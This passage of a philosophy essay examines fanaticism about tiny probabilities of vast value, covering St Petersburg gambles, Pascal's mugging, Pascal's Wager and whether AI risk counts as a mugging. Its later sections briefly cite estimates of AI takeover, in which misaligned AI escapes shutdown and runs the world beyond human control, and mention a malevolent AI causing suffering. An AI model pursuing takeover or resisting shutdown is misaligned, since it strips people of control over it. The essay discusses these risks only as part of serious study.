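He could restrict Separability to gambles with finitely many outcomes. This restricted principle is consistent with stochastic dominance, and Russell proves that the two together imply fanaticism if gains in one place can always make up for losses in another. But Russell asks what reason could support the restricted principle without also supporting the full one. The reason can't simply be that distant events are irrelevant when they are the same whichever option a person chooses, because the bonus coin is also the same whichever option they choose.

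We can keep separability without restriction if each region of the universe has its own cap on value. On that view, once a distant galaxy is good enough, no improvement there can make up for a large loss here. This avoids the contradiction from the bonus coin, but it also means that fanaticism is false.

### Gambles better than anything they can pay

Adelstein himself shows that fanatics also violate Negative Reflection, one of the premises of the Indology argument. Suppose a second gamble, settled by separate coin flips, has the same odds as the St Petersburg gamble, but each prize is one smaller. The St Petersburg gamble dominates it. Now a fanatic who goes by expected value learns that the St Petersburg gamble has paid 16. She doesn't yet know what the inferior gamble has paid, so its expected value is still infinite, and she would rather have it than 16. She would prefer it whatever number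 she learned.

Russell shows that the problem doesn't depend on expected values. If fanaticism is true, there is a series of payouts such that a 1/4 chance of the second is better than getting the first for certain, a 1/8 chance of the third is better than getting the second for certain, and so on. A gamble that pays the first with chance 1/2, the second with chance 1/4, the third with chance 1/8, and so on is then better than anything it could pay. Stochastic dominance and Negative Reflection therefore imply that fanaticism is false. But Wilkinson uses both, along with Background Independence, to argue that it is true. Given totalism, which he assumes, his premises cannot all be correct.

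The violation can also cost money. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, describe Lin, who values each extra dollar equally and owns a ticket for a St Petersburg gamble. A stranger across town offers to swap it for a ticket to a separate St Petersburg gamble plus $100. The round trip costs $50, so Lin expects to come out ahead. When she arrives, she learns that the stranger's ticket has paid $16. Her own unsettled ticket is worth more to her than any finite sum, so she would refuse the swap whatever the stranger's ticket had paid, and she goes home $50 poorer.

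Foresight doesn't solve the problem. In another version, the stranger will visit Lin, tell her what her ticket has paid, and then offer to swap tickets for $100. Lin knows she will agree to swap, whatever the amount, and that now looks to her like a waste of $100. So she pays $50 to avoid the visit, although she could have kept both her ticket and the $50 by letting the stranger in and refusing to swap.

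Some gambles have no expected value. Adelstein describes one with a 1/2 chance of gaining 2² units of value, a 1/4 chance of losing 4⁴, a 1/8 chance of gaining 8⁸, and so on. Multiplying each payout by its probability gives 2, −64, 2,097,152 and then about −10¹⁸, so the running total swings between larger and larger positive and negative numbers and never settles. If a person thinks an ordinary action has any chance of leading to such a gamble, that action may have no expected value either. Adelstein hopes that mathematicians can solve this. If they can't, he thinks the result would be tragic but not a good enough reason to reject fanaticism. It would still be a serious problem, because the theory would no longer rank the actions it is supposed to help people choose between.

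### Whether infinite cases count

Adelstein's main reply is that many sound principles fail when infinities are involved. For example, a full hotel with infinitely many rooms can make space for a new guest by moving everyone along one room, but nobody concludes that a full hotel with 100 rooms could do the same. He thinks that principles about risk can likewise fail for St Petersburg gambles and remain sound elsewhere. He says that non-fanatics violate these principles in ordinary finite cases.

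This is true of the Martians, since their die has only 100 sides. But it isn't true of the Indus Valley, where there must be no limit to how bad the past could have been. If there were a limit, Safe would guarantee a total one better than the minimum and Risky would not, so Risky couldn't dominate. Adelstein also objects that the bonus coin makes X and Y depend on each other in a contrived way, and says Wilkinson's argument needs no correlation. The Indus Valley case does not need one, but it needs infinitely many outcomes. The Martian case does need a correlation, so neither argument avoids both of Adelstein's complaints about Russell's.

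He does better when he objects only to gambles whose payouts grow at least as fast as their probabilities shrink. He would restrict Negative Reflection so that it doesn't apply when a quantity's expected value is greater than any value it could have. This exempts the St Petersburg gamble but not the Indus Valley in the example above, whose expected value is zero. The Indology argument can then proceed without contradicting fanaticism.

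A commenter on the EA Forum replied that almost all the arguments for the finite principles also support the infinite versions, which imply bounded utility. Making exceptions, the commenter argued, weakens the case for fanaticism. Russell and Isaacs defend this view in detail. They start from the Sure Thing Principle, a central part of standard decision theory. It says that if one option is at least as good as another whichever of several possibilities is true, it is at least as good overall. Their Countable Sure Thing Principle extends this to infinitely many possibilities, each with some chance of being true.

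One reason to accept the finite principle is that people who violate it can end up with less than they could have had merely because they learned something, as Lin does. Another is that a person should follow the advice of a friend who shares her aims and knows more than she does, but Lin would rather commit to the swap in advance than let such a friend decide. Russell and Isaacs add that questions with infinitely many possible answers are ordinary. For example, someone about to look out of a window has no finite list of everything she might see.

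Adelstein suggests that a fanatic could commit in advance to the better gamble. But he objects to resolute risk discounters on the grounds that their plans can become absurd, and the same objection applies to Lin. If the stranger's ticket pays $2, her plan requires her to give up something worth more to her than any finite sum for $102.

He also argues that everyone faces these puzzles. Suppose two boxes each contain a random whole number, with every number equally likely, and the owner receives that much value. A person who opens either box will want to swap it for the other, since almost all numbers are larger than the one she has seen. Even someone with bounded utility would want to swap. But standard probability theory doesn't allow such a lottery, because if every number has a chance of zero, the chances add up to zero rather than one. The Countable Sure Thing Principle also doesn't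 apply to this lottery, because the principle covers only possibilities with some chance of being true. The St Petersburg gamble, by contrast, has ordinary probabilities, and someone with bounded utility can give it a finite value and avoid Lin's mistake. The trouble therefore comes partly from how fanatics value the payouts.

The commenter's claim that the infinite principles imply bounded utility needs qualification. The principles rule out an endless series of prizes, each at least twice as good as the last, and so rule out fanaticism about finite goods. But Russell and Isaacs show that the principles allow one thing to be infinitely better than another. For example, a person could consistently prefer any chance of visiting an aquarium to a certain visit to a park. The principles might therefore permit the infinity obsession behind Pascal's Wager even if they rule out fanaticism.

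Negative Reflection also faces a problem that doesn't involve infinity. Suppose a mountain hike and a night at the theatre are so different that neither is better, and that adding a free sticker to one of them doesn't change this. Option A is the hike and a sticker if a coin lands heads, and the theatre on tails. Option B is the theatre on heads and the hike on tails. A stochastically dominates B, because it offers the same chances of the same outings, plus a possible sticker. Yet however the coin lands, A's outcome isn't better than B's. Someone who accepts incomparable goods and stochastic dominance must therefore reject Negative Reflection even for a single coin toss, and can ignore the Indology argument. Adelstein could deny that any goods are incomparable, as Russell is inclined to.

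Russell offers fanatics another argument, which replaces Negative Reflection with the finite Sure Thing Principle. If the utility of n happy lives is −2⁻ⁿ, it rises from −1 towards a cap of 0 as n grows, so no prize is good enough to justify every long shot. Adding a fixed number of lives elsewhere divides every utility by the same number, so Background Independence holds. But if n can be negative, to represent unhappy lives, utility has no lower limit. Ten unhappy lives have a utility of −1,024, and each further one doubles the loss, so someone with this utility function is a fanatic about preventing bad outcomes.

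With a few further assumptions, Russell proves that the Sure Thing Principle and Background Independence together imply fanaticism about good outcomes, bad outcomes or both. This proof supports Adelstein's case better than the Indology argument does, because none of its principles involves infinitely many possibilities. But it may show only that people should be fanatical about preventing harm, and it won't persuade risk discounters, who reject the Sure Thing Principle. Russell doesn't claim to know whether fanaticism is true, and he finds every consistent position very strange.

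## The reply to the mugger, and what a fanatic should do about AI risk

Adelstein thinks that in real life a fanatic should refuse to pay the wizard who promises infinite utility, but not because the odds are too low to matter.

If she pays, more people will probably come to her claiming to be wizards, which Adelstein thinks would lower her long-term chance of bringing about infinite value. A real wizard might also be so annoyed by the impostors that he makes her lose infinite utility. She could also use the money in ways that are more likely to produce infinite value. Giving it to charity might strengthen a bond with the recipient that lasts forever in an afterlife, or help humanity reach a future in which infinite value is possible. Even spending it on herself might produce infinite value if her brain contains infinitely many conscious parts, which Adelstein considers more likely than the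 stranger's story.

Adelstein then sets these reasons aside by supposing she knows for certain that nothing except paying can affect infinite value. In that case, he says she should pay, because this is just another choice between a sure finite good and a tiny chance of an infinite one. He suspects that people resist this conclusion partly because they would feel foolish paying.

Anyone who accepts Adelstein's earlier arguments about infinite payoffs should accept this second answer. The first answer is less secure because it relies on guesses about tiny probabilities. Adelstein says that giving to the charity is probably better, but he doesn't estimate the chance that the stranger is honest or the chance that a charity will produce infinite value. His claim is plausible when the stranger has no evidence. But if the stranger performed a trick nobody could explain, the fanatic would have to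 compare the options again, and fanaticism doesn't guarantee that she would still choose the charity.

### Ranking infinite prospects

Comparing actions with infinite expected value also requires a rule. In the usual arithmetic of infinity, half of infinity is still infinity, so if every action has some chance of infinite value and none of infinite harm, all actions have the same expected value. Adelstein rejects this in *Philanthropy With Infinite Stakes* with the example of Bob, who must choose between two bets on a billion-sided die. One gives him eternal reward on every number but the last and eternal torture on the last, and the other does the reverse. Bob obviously shouldn't treat the two bets as equally good.

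Adelstein prefers hyperreal numbers, a system in which infinite quantities can differ in size. If ω is an infinite number, 5ω is five times as large, and a higher chance of ω is worth more than a lower one. He doesn't do the calculations, and where possible he treats infinity as a very large finite number.

This gives the right answer for Bob, but it also lets the wizard raise his offer. ω² is infinitely larger than ω, so a one-in-googolplex chance of ω² happy people is worth infinitely more than a near certainty of ω. The fanatic would then also need a likelier way to produce ω² happy people, and the wizard could then offer ω³. Adelstein could say that charities also have some chance of producing each of these infinities, but he would have to make more guesses of the same kind.

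### The finite mugger

Bostrom's mugger offers only finite rewards. If giving the money to charity offers a better chance of infinite value than handing it over, no finite number of happy days can outweigh that. Adelstein's reply therefore works against this mugger, but only for someone who already puts infinite value first. The mugger can still persuade a fanatic who cares only about finite payoffs. If the best other use of her money is worth a million happy days in expectation, and she thinks he has a 1 in 10¹⁶ chance of keeping his word, he only has to promise more than 10²² days.

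In the comments on his EA Forum post, Wilkinson says he doesn't think the prospect of further muggings solves the problem. Suppose a person values losing $5 at −5 and losing every dollar she will ever earn at −5,000,000. If p is the chance that the mugger can and will deliver, a promise worth more than 5,000,000/p would, in expectation, compensate her for a lifetime of muggings. Wilkinson suspects the answer has to do with the mugger being another agent who is bargaining to get what he wants, and that an expected value maximiser with a richer rule for such encounters could avoid paying. He calls this speculation and has no concrete proposal.

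One possibility is to plan ahead. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) continues Bostrom's dialogue, introducing a gang of muggers who ask each victim for the odds that they are honest before making an offer. Pascal's friend Arnauld advises him to allow for mistakes in his estimates. Suppose half of the muggers have a 1 in 10¹⁶ chance of being honest and the other half 1 in 10²⁰, but Pascal can't tell them apart and guesses at random. The average chance is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Each mugger offers 1.5/p days for a wallet worth one day, where p is Pascal's guess at the chance that the mugger is honest.

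If Pascal guesses the higher chance, the offer is 1.5 × 10¹⁶ days, which is worth only about 0.75 of a day at the average chance, so he should plan to refuse. If he guesses the lower chance, the offer is 1.5 × 10²⁰ days, worth about 7,500 days by the same measure, so he should plan to accept. He therefore refuses the muggers who seem more honest and pays the ones who seem less so. If he tends to overestimate small chances, he should refuse some better offers too, but some offer will always be large enough to accept.

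### Intuitions about small risks and large numbers

Most people feel sure that they shouldn't pay, even under Adelstein's stipulation. He argues that this feeling is unreliable because people are bad at judging small risks and large numbers. He quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on a study by Howard Kunreuther and colleagues, who found that people would pay no more, on average, to insure against a 1 in 100,000 risk than against a 1 in 1 million or 1 in 10 million risk. In a survey for Exxon, people offered about $80 to save 2,000 birds and $88 to save 200,000.

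The original studies support the narrower conclusion that people judge a small probability or a large number badly when they see it in isolation. Kunreuther, Nathan Novemsky and Daniel Kahneman, in *Making Low Probabilities Useful* (2001), found that people could distinguish small risks when they had detailed comparisons with other risks. In the bird survey, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups about the different numbers of birds, so nobody offered an extra $8 for another 198,000 birds. Someone thinking about the mugger can work out the comparison on paper.

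These biases also don't always make people less willing to pay. People who would pay as much to insure against a 1 in 10 million risk as against a risk 100 times larger aren't treating the smaller risk as zero. The biases may also affect the intuitions that support fanaticism. Each of the devil's swaps in Beckstead and Thomas's story looks attractive partly because a tenth of one per cent feels like nothing. If people would recoil from paying whether or not it was right, their recoil is weaker evidence that paying is wrong, but this doesn't show that paying is right.

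The philosopher Jacob Barrett (*In Defence of Moderation*, 2024) grants that first reactions may be biased, but says that his opposition to fanaticism grows stronger the more he reflects. One of his reasons is that nobody can be completely certain that infinite value is out of reach, so a fanatic should constantly look for actions that make it even slightly more likely. Barrett thinks this is absurd. Adelstein accepts that people should maximise the chance of infinite value whatever else they must give up, so the two disagree mainly about whether these implications are bad enough to refute fanaticism.

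### Pascal's Wager

Religion is an obvious possible source of infinite value. In *Pascal's Wager Is A Good Argument*, Adelstein imagines someone who gives Christianity a 1 in 30,000 chance of being true and, if it is true, a 10% chance that believing it will increase her eternal reward. Becoming a Christian then gives her a 1 in 300,000 chance of a greater eternal reward. Adelstein compares this to a career that lowers the chance of the world ending by 1 in 300,000, which he thinks would be valuable.

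He answers the objection that there are many religions by saying that a person should choose the most likely one, other things being equal. He answers the objection that nobody can choose what to believe by saying that religions mostly ask for commitment, and that praying or attending services can make belief more likely. A commenter objected that possible gods with opposite demands cancel out, but they do so only if they are equally likely. Barrett, who is unsympathetic to fanaticism, thinks it would be suspiciously convenient if such chances always balanced exactly. Askell (2012) says in *Common objections to Pascal's wager* that many ways of avoiding the Wager are worse than accepting it.

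Adelstein hasn't taken the Wager himself. In that post he mostly blames his own psychology, but in *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* he says that affirming a major religion isn't the best way to bring about infinite value. The second explanation resembles his reply to the wizard and relies on the same sort of guesswork.

The political commentator Richard Hanania objects that the Wager rewards cruelty. If Christianity and Hinduism seem about equally plausible, the Wager favours Christianity only because the traditional Christian hell lasts forever, while Hindu hells eventually end. Among Christian sects, it favours the most vengeful. Hanania compares choosing a religion this way to giving in to terrorism. He would happily ignore a 1 in 300,000 chance, but he gives Christianity about a 2% chance of being true, so he can't dismiss the Wager as too improbable.

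Adelstein can reply that his version doesn't need hell, since belief might bring someone to heaven sooner or improve her time there. He also thinks a perfectly good God would be more likely to reward sincere seekers than to punish them for choosing wrongly. But he says nobody should put the chance of an eternal hell at zero, and a fanatic can't ignore an infinite threat just because it is unjust. The fanatic could argue that the worst threats are less believable because preachers have an incentive to exaggerate, but that only lowers the probability of eternal punishment without making it zero.

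### Whether AI risk is a Pascal's Mugging

Some people dismiss work on AI risk for the same reason they dismiss the mugger, because any one person is very unlikely to prevent a catastrophe. Adelstein replies that a small chance of making a difference is not the same as a small chance of catastrophe. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) notes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation, counting only people alive today. If 10,000 mathematicians contributed equally, each would have a one in 10 million chance of preventing extinction, but would still save more than 800 lives in expectation.

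Adelstein thinks people should seriously reconsider if they find themselves dismissing a risk above about 1 in 10,000 as a Pascal's Mugging. His own estimates of AI risk are far higher. He has put the chance that misaligned AI will kill or disempower everyone at 2.6%. He gives a 90% chance that companies will build superintelligent agents, a 30% chance that current training methods will then fail to make them safe, a 30% chance that better methods will fail too, a 40% chance that near misses won't lead people to shut the AI down, and an 80% chance that it could then succeed:

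0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026

In *The Basic Case For Doom*, he divides the argument into four steps and gets about 6%.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, is more worried. Speaking as a private citizen, he said the risk of an AI takeover over the next year looks "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing goals and running the world, with humans unable to stop them (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). That might not mean extinction, though he thinks many people could die.

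Adelstein's distinction answers someone who ignores unlikely catastrophes, but it doesn't answer everyone who discounts small probabilities. Barrett compares a charity that will certainly save 1,000 lives with research that has a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance of producing 10²⁷ lives. A tail discounter prefers the charity. But if there is also an independent 1% chance that 10²⁷ lives will exist whatever she does, the research slightly increases a probability she already takes seriously, so she switches to it. Barrett finds this counterintuitive and is drawn to a view that ignores tiny chances of making an enormous difference. On that view, a one in 10 million chance of preventing extinction could count for nothing, even if extinction were quite likely. But if all 10,000 mathematicians reasoned this way, they would give up the eight million expected lives. Adelstein's case of the 1,000 people who all play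 safe raises the same problem.

Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2020) describes a mugger who exploits research on existential risk. He appeals to plausible facts about the long-term future and realistic estimates of the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect it, rather than claiming magic powers. For example, Bostrom estimates that 10⁵² people could live in the future if things go well. A 1 in 10⁴⁰ chance that giving up a wallet will secure that future would then be worth a trillion lives in expectation.

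Adelstein's distinction doesn't help here, because handing over the wallet is very unlikely to make a difference even if catastrophe is likely. His advice to look for better uses of the money is more useful. The same future people are at stake whatever the victim does, so this mugger can't keep raising the prize, and a donation to AI safety research is more likely to help those people than a payment to a thief. The victim can refuse to pay, but the mugger's argument still gives her a reason to spend the money on the far future.

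Adelstein thinks people should be longtermists, making the far future a key moral priority, even if they reject fanaticism. A risk of several per cent is too large for most discounters to ignore, and as Tarsney pointed out, a tail discounter cares about small changes to a middling probability of extinction. Adelstein adds that bounded utility may make little difference in practice. In his simple model, value counts fully between −100 quadrillion and 100 quadrillion units, and not at all beyond. Someone certain that the world's value is now zero would consider a one in a billion chance of a billion units as good as a guaranteed single unit. The model favours his case because its cap is so far away. If the world's value were already close to the cap, even a vast future would add little. The model also doesn't address the position of people who, like Barrett, discount their own chance of making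 a difference.

### Where a fanatic should give

In *Philanthropy With Infinite Stakes*, Adelstein ranks charities by how well they promote infinite value. Those recommended by GiveWell, which looks for cost-effective ways to help people, do reasonably well. Helping someone might strengthen an eternal relationship with them, or history might repeat forever and multiply the benefit. But these possibilities would also multiply the value of other good charities, so they don't make GiveWell's choices rank above charities that would otherwise do more good.

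Charities that spread Christianity probably do better, depending on the donor's religious views. But even if Christianity is certainly true, each dollar adds far less than one person to heaven in expectation. Research on preventing astronomical suffering is perhaps better still, because a malevolent AI might find a way to make people suffer forever. Adelstein doesn't know how effective this research is, though.

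He puts longtermist charities first because there is some chance that the future will contain infinitely many people, all of whom might go to heaven. Future people will also know more about how to produce infinite value. He recommends reducing existential risk and making future people more likely to be wise, cooperative and willing to reflect on morality.

This is close to what many effective altruists already support, and a commenter on the EA Forum found that overlap implausible. The commenter argued that a consistent fanatic wouldn't care whether the future was full of happy people. If a stable totalitarian regime offered a slightly better chance of infinite value, the fanatic should fund that instead. The fanatic might also want to fill the universe with computers that search for ways to produce infinite value, and to build a fanatical AI rather than one aligned with human values.

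Adelstein replied that fanaticism had made him only "a bit more" longtermist. He thinks one of the more plausible routes to infinite value is that God exists and people who help each other strengthen their relationships forever, which mostly favours conventional good deeds. He also thinks people should be uncertain about ethics, so they should want AI to reflect on it.

The appeal to God depends on another guess about probabilities. A fanatic should abandon conventional good deeds if some strange project has even a slightly better chance of producing the same infinite value. The case for reflection is stronger, because someone who doesn't yet know which project is best has good reason to keep humanity alive and learning. But reflection may only postpone the strange projects. If wiser people or AIs concluded that the totalitarian regime offered the best chance of infinite value, a fanatic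 would have to want them to create it.
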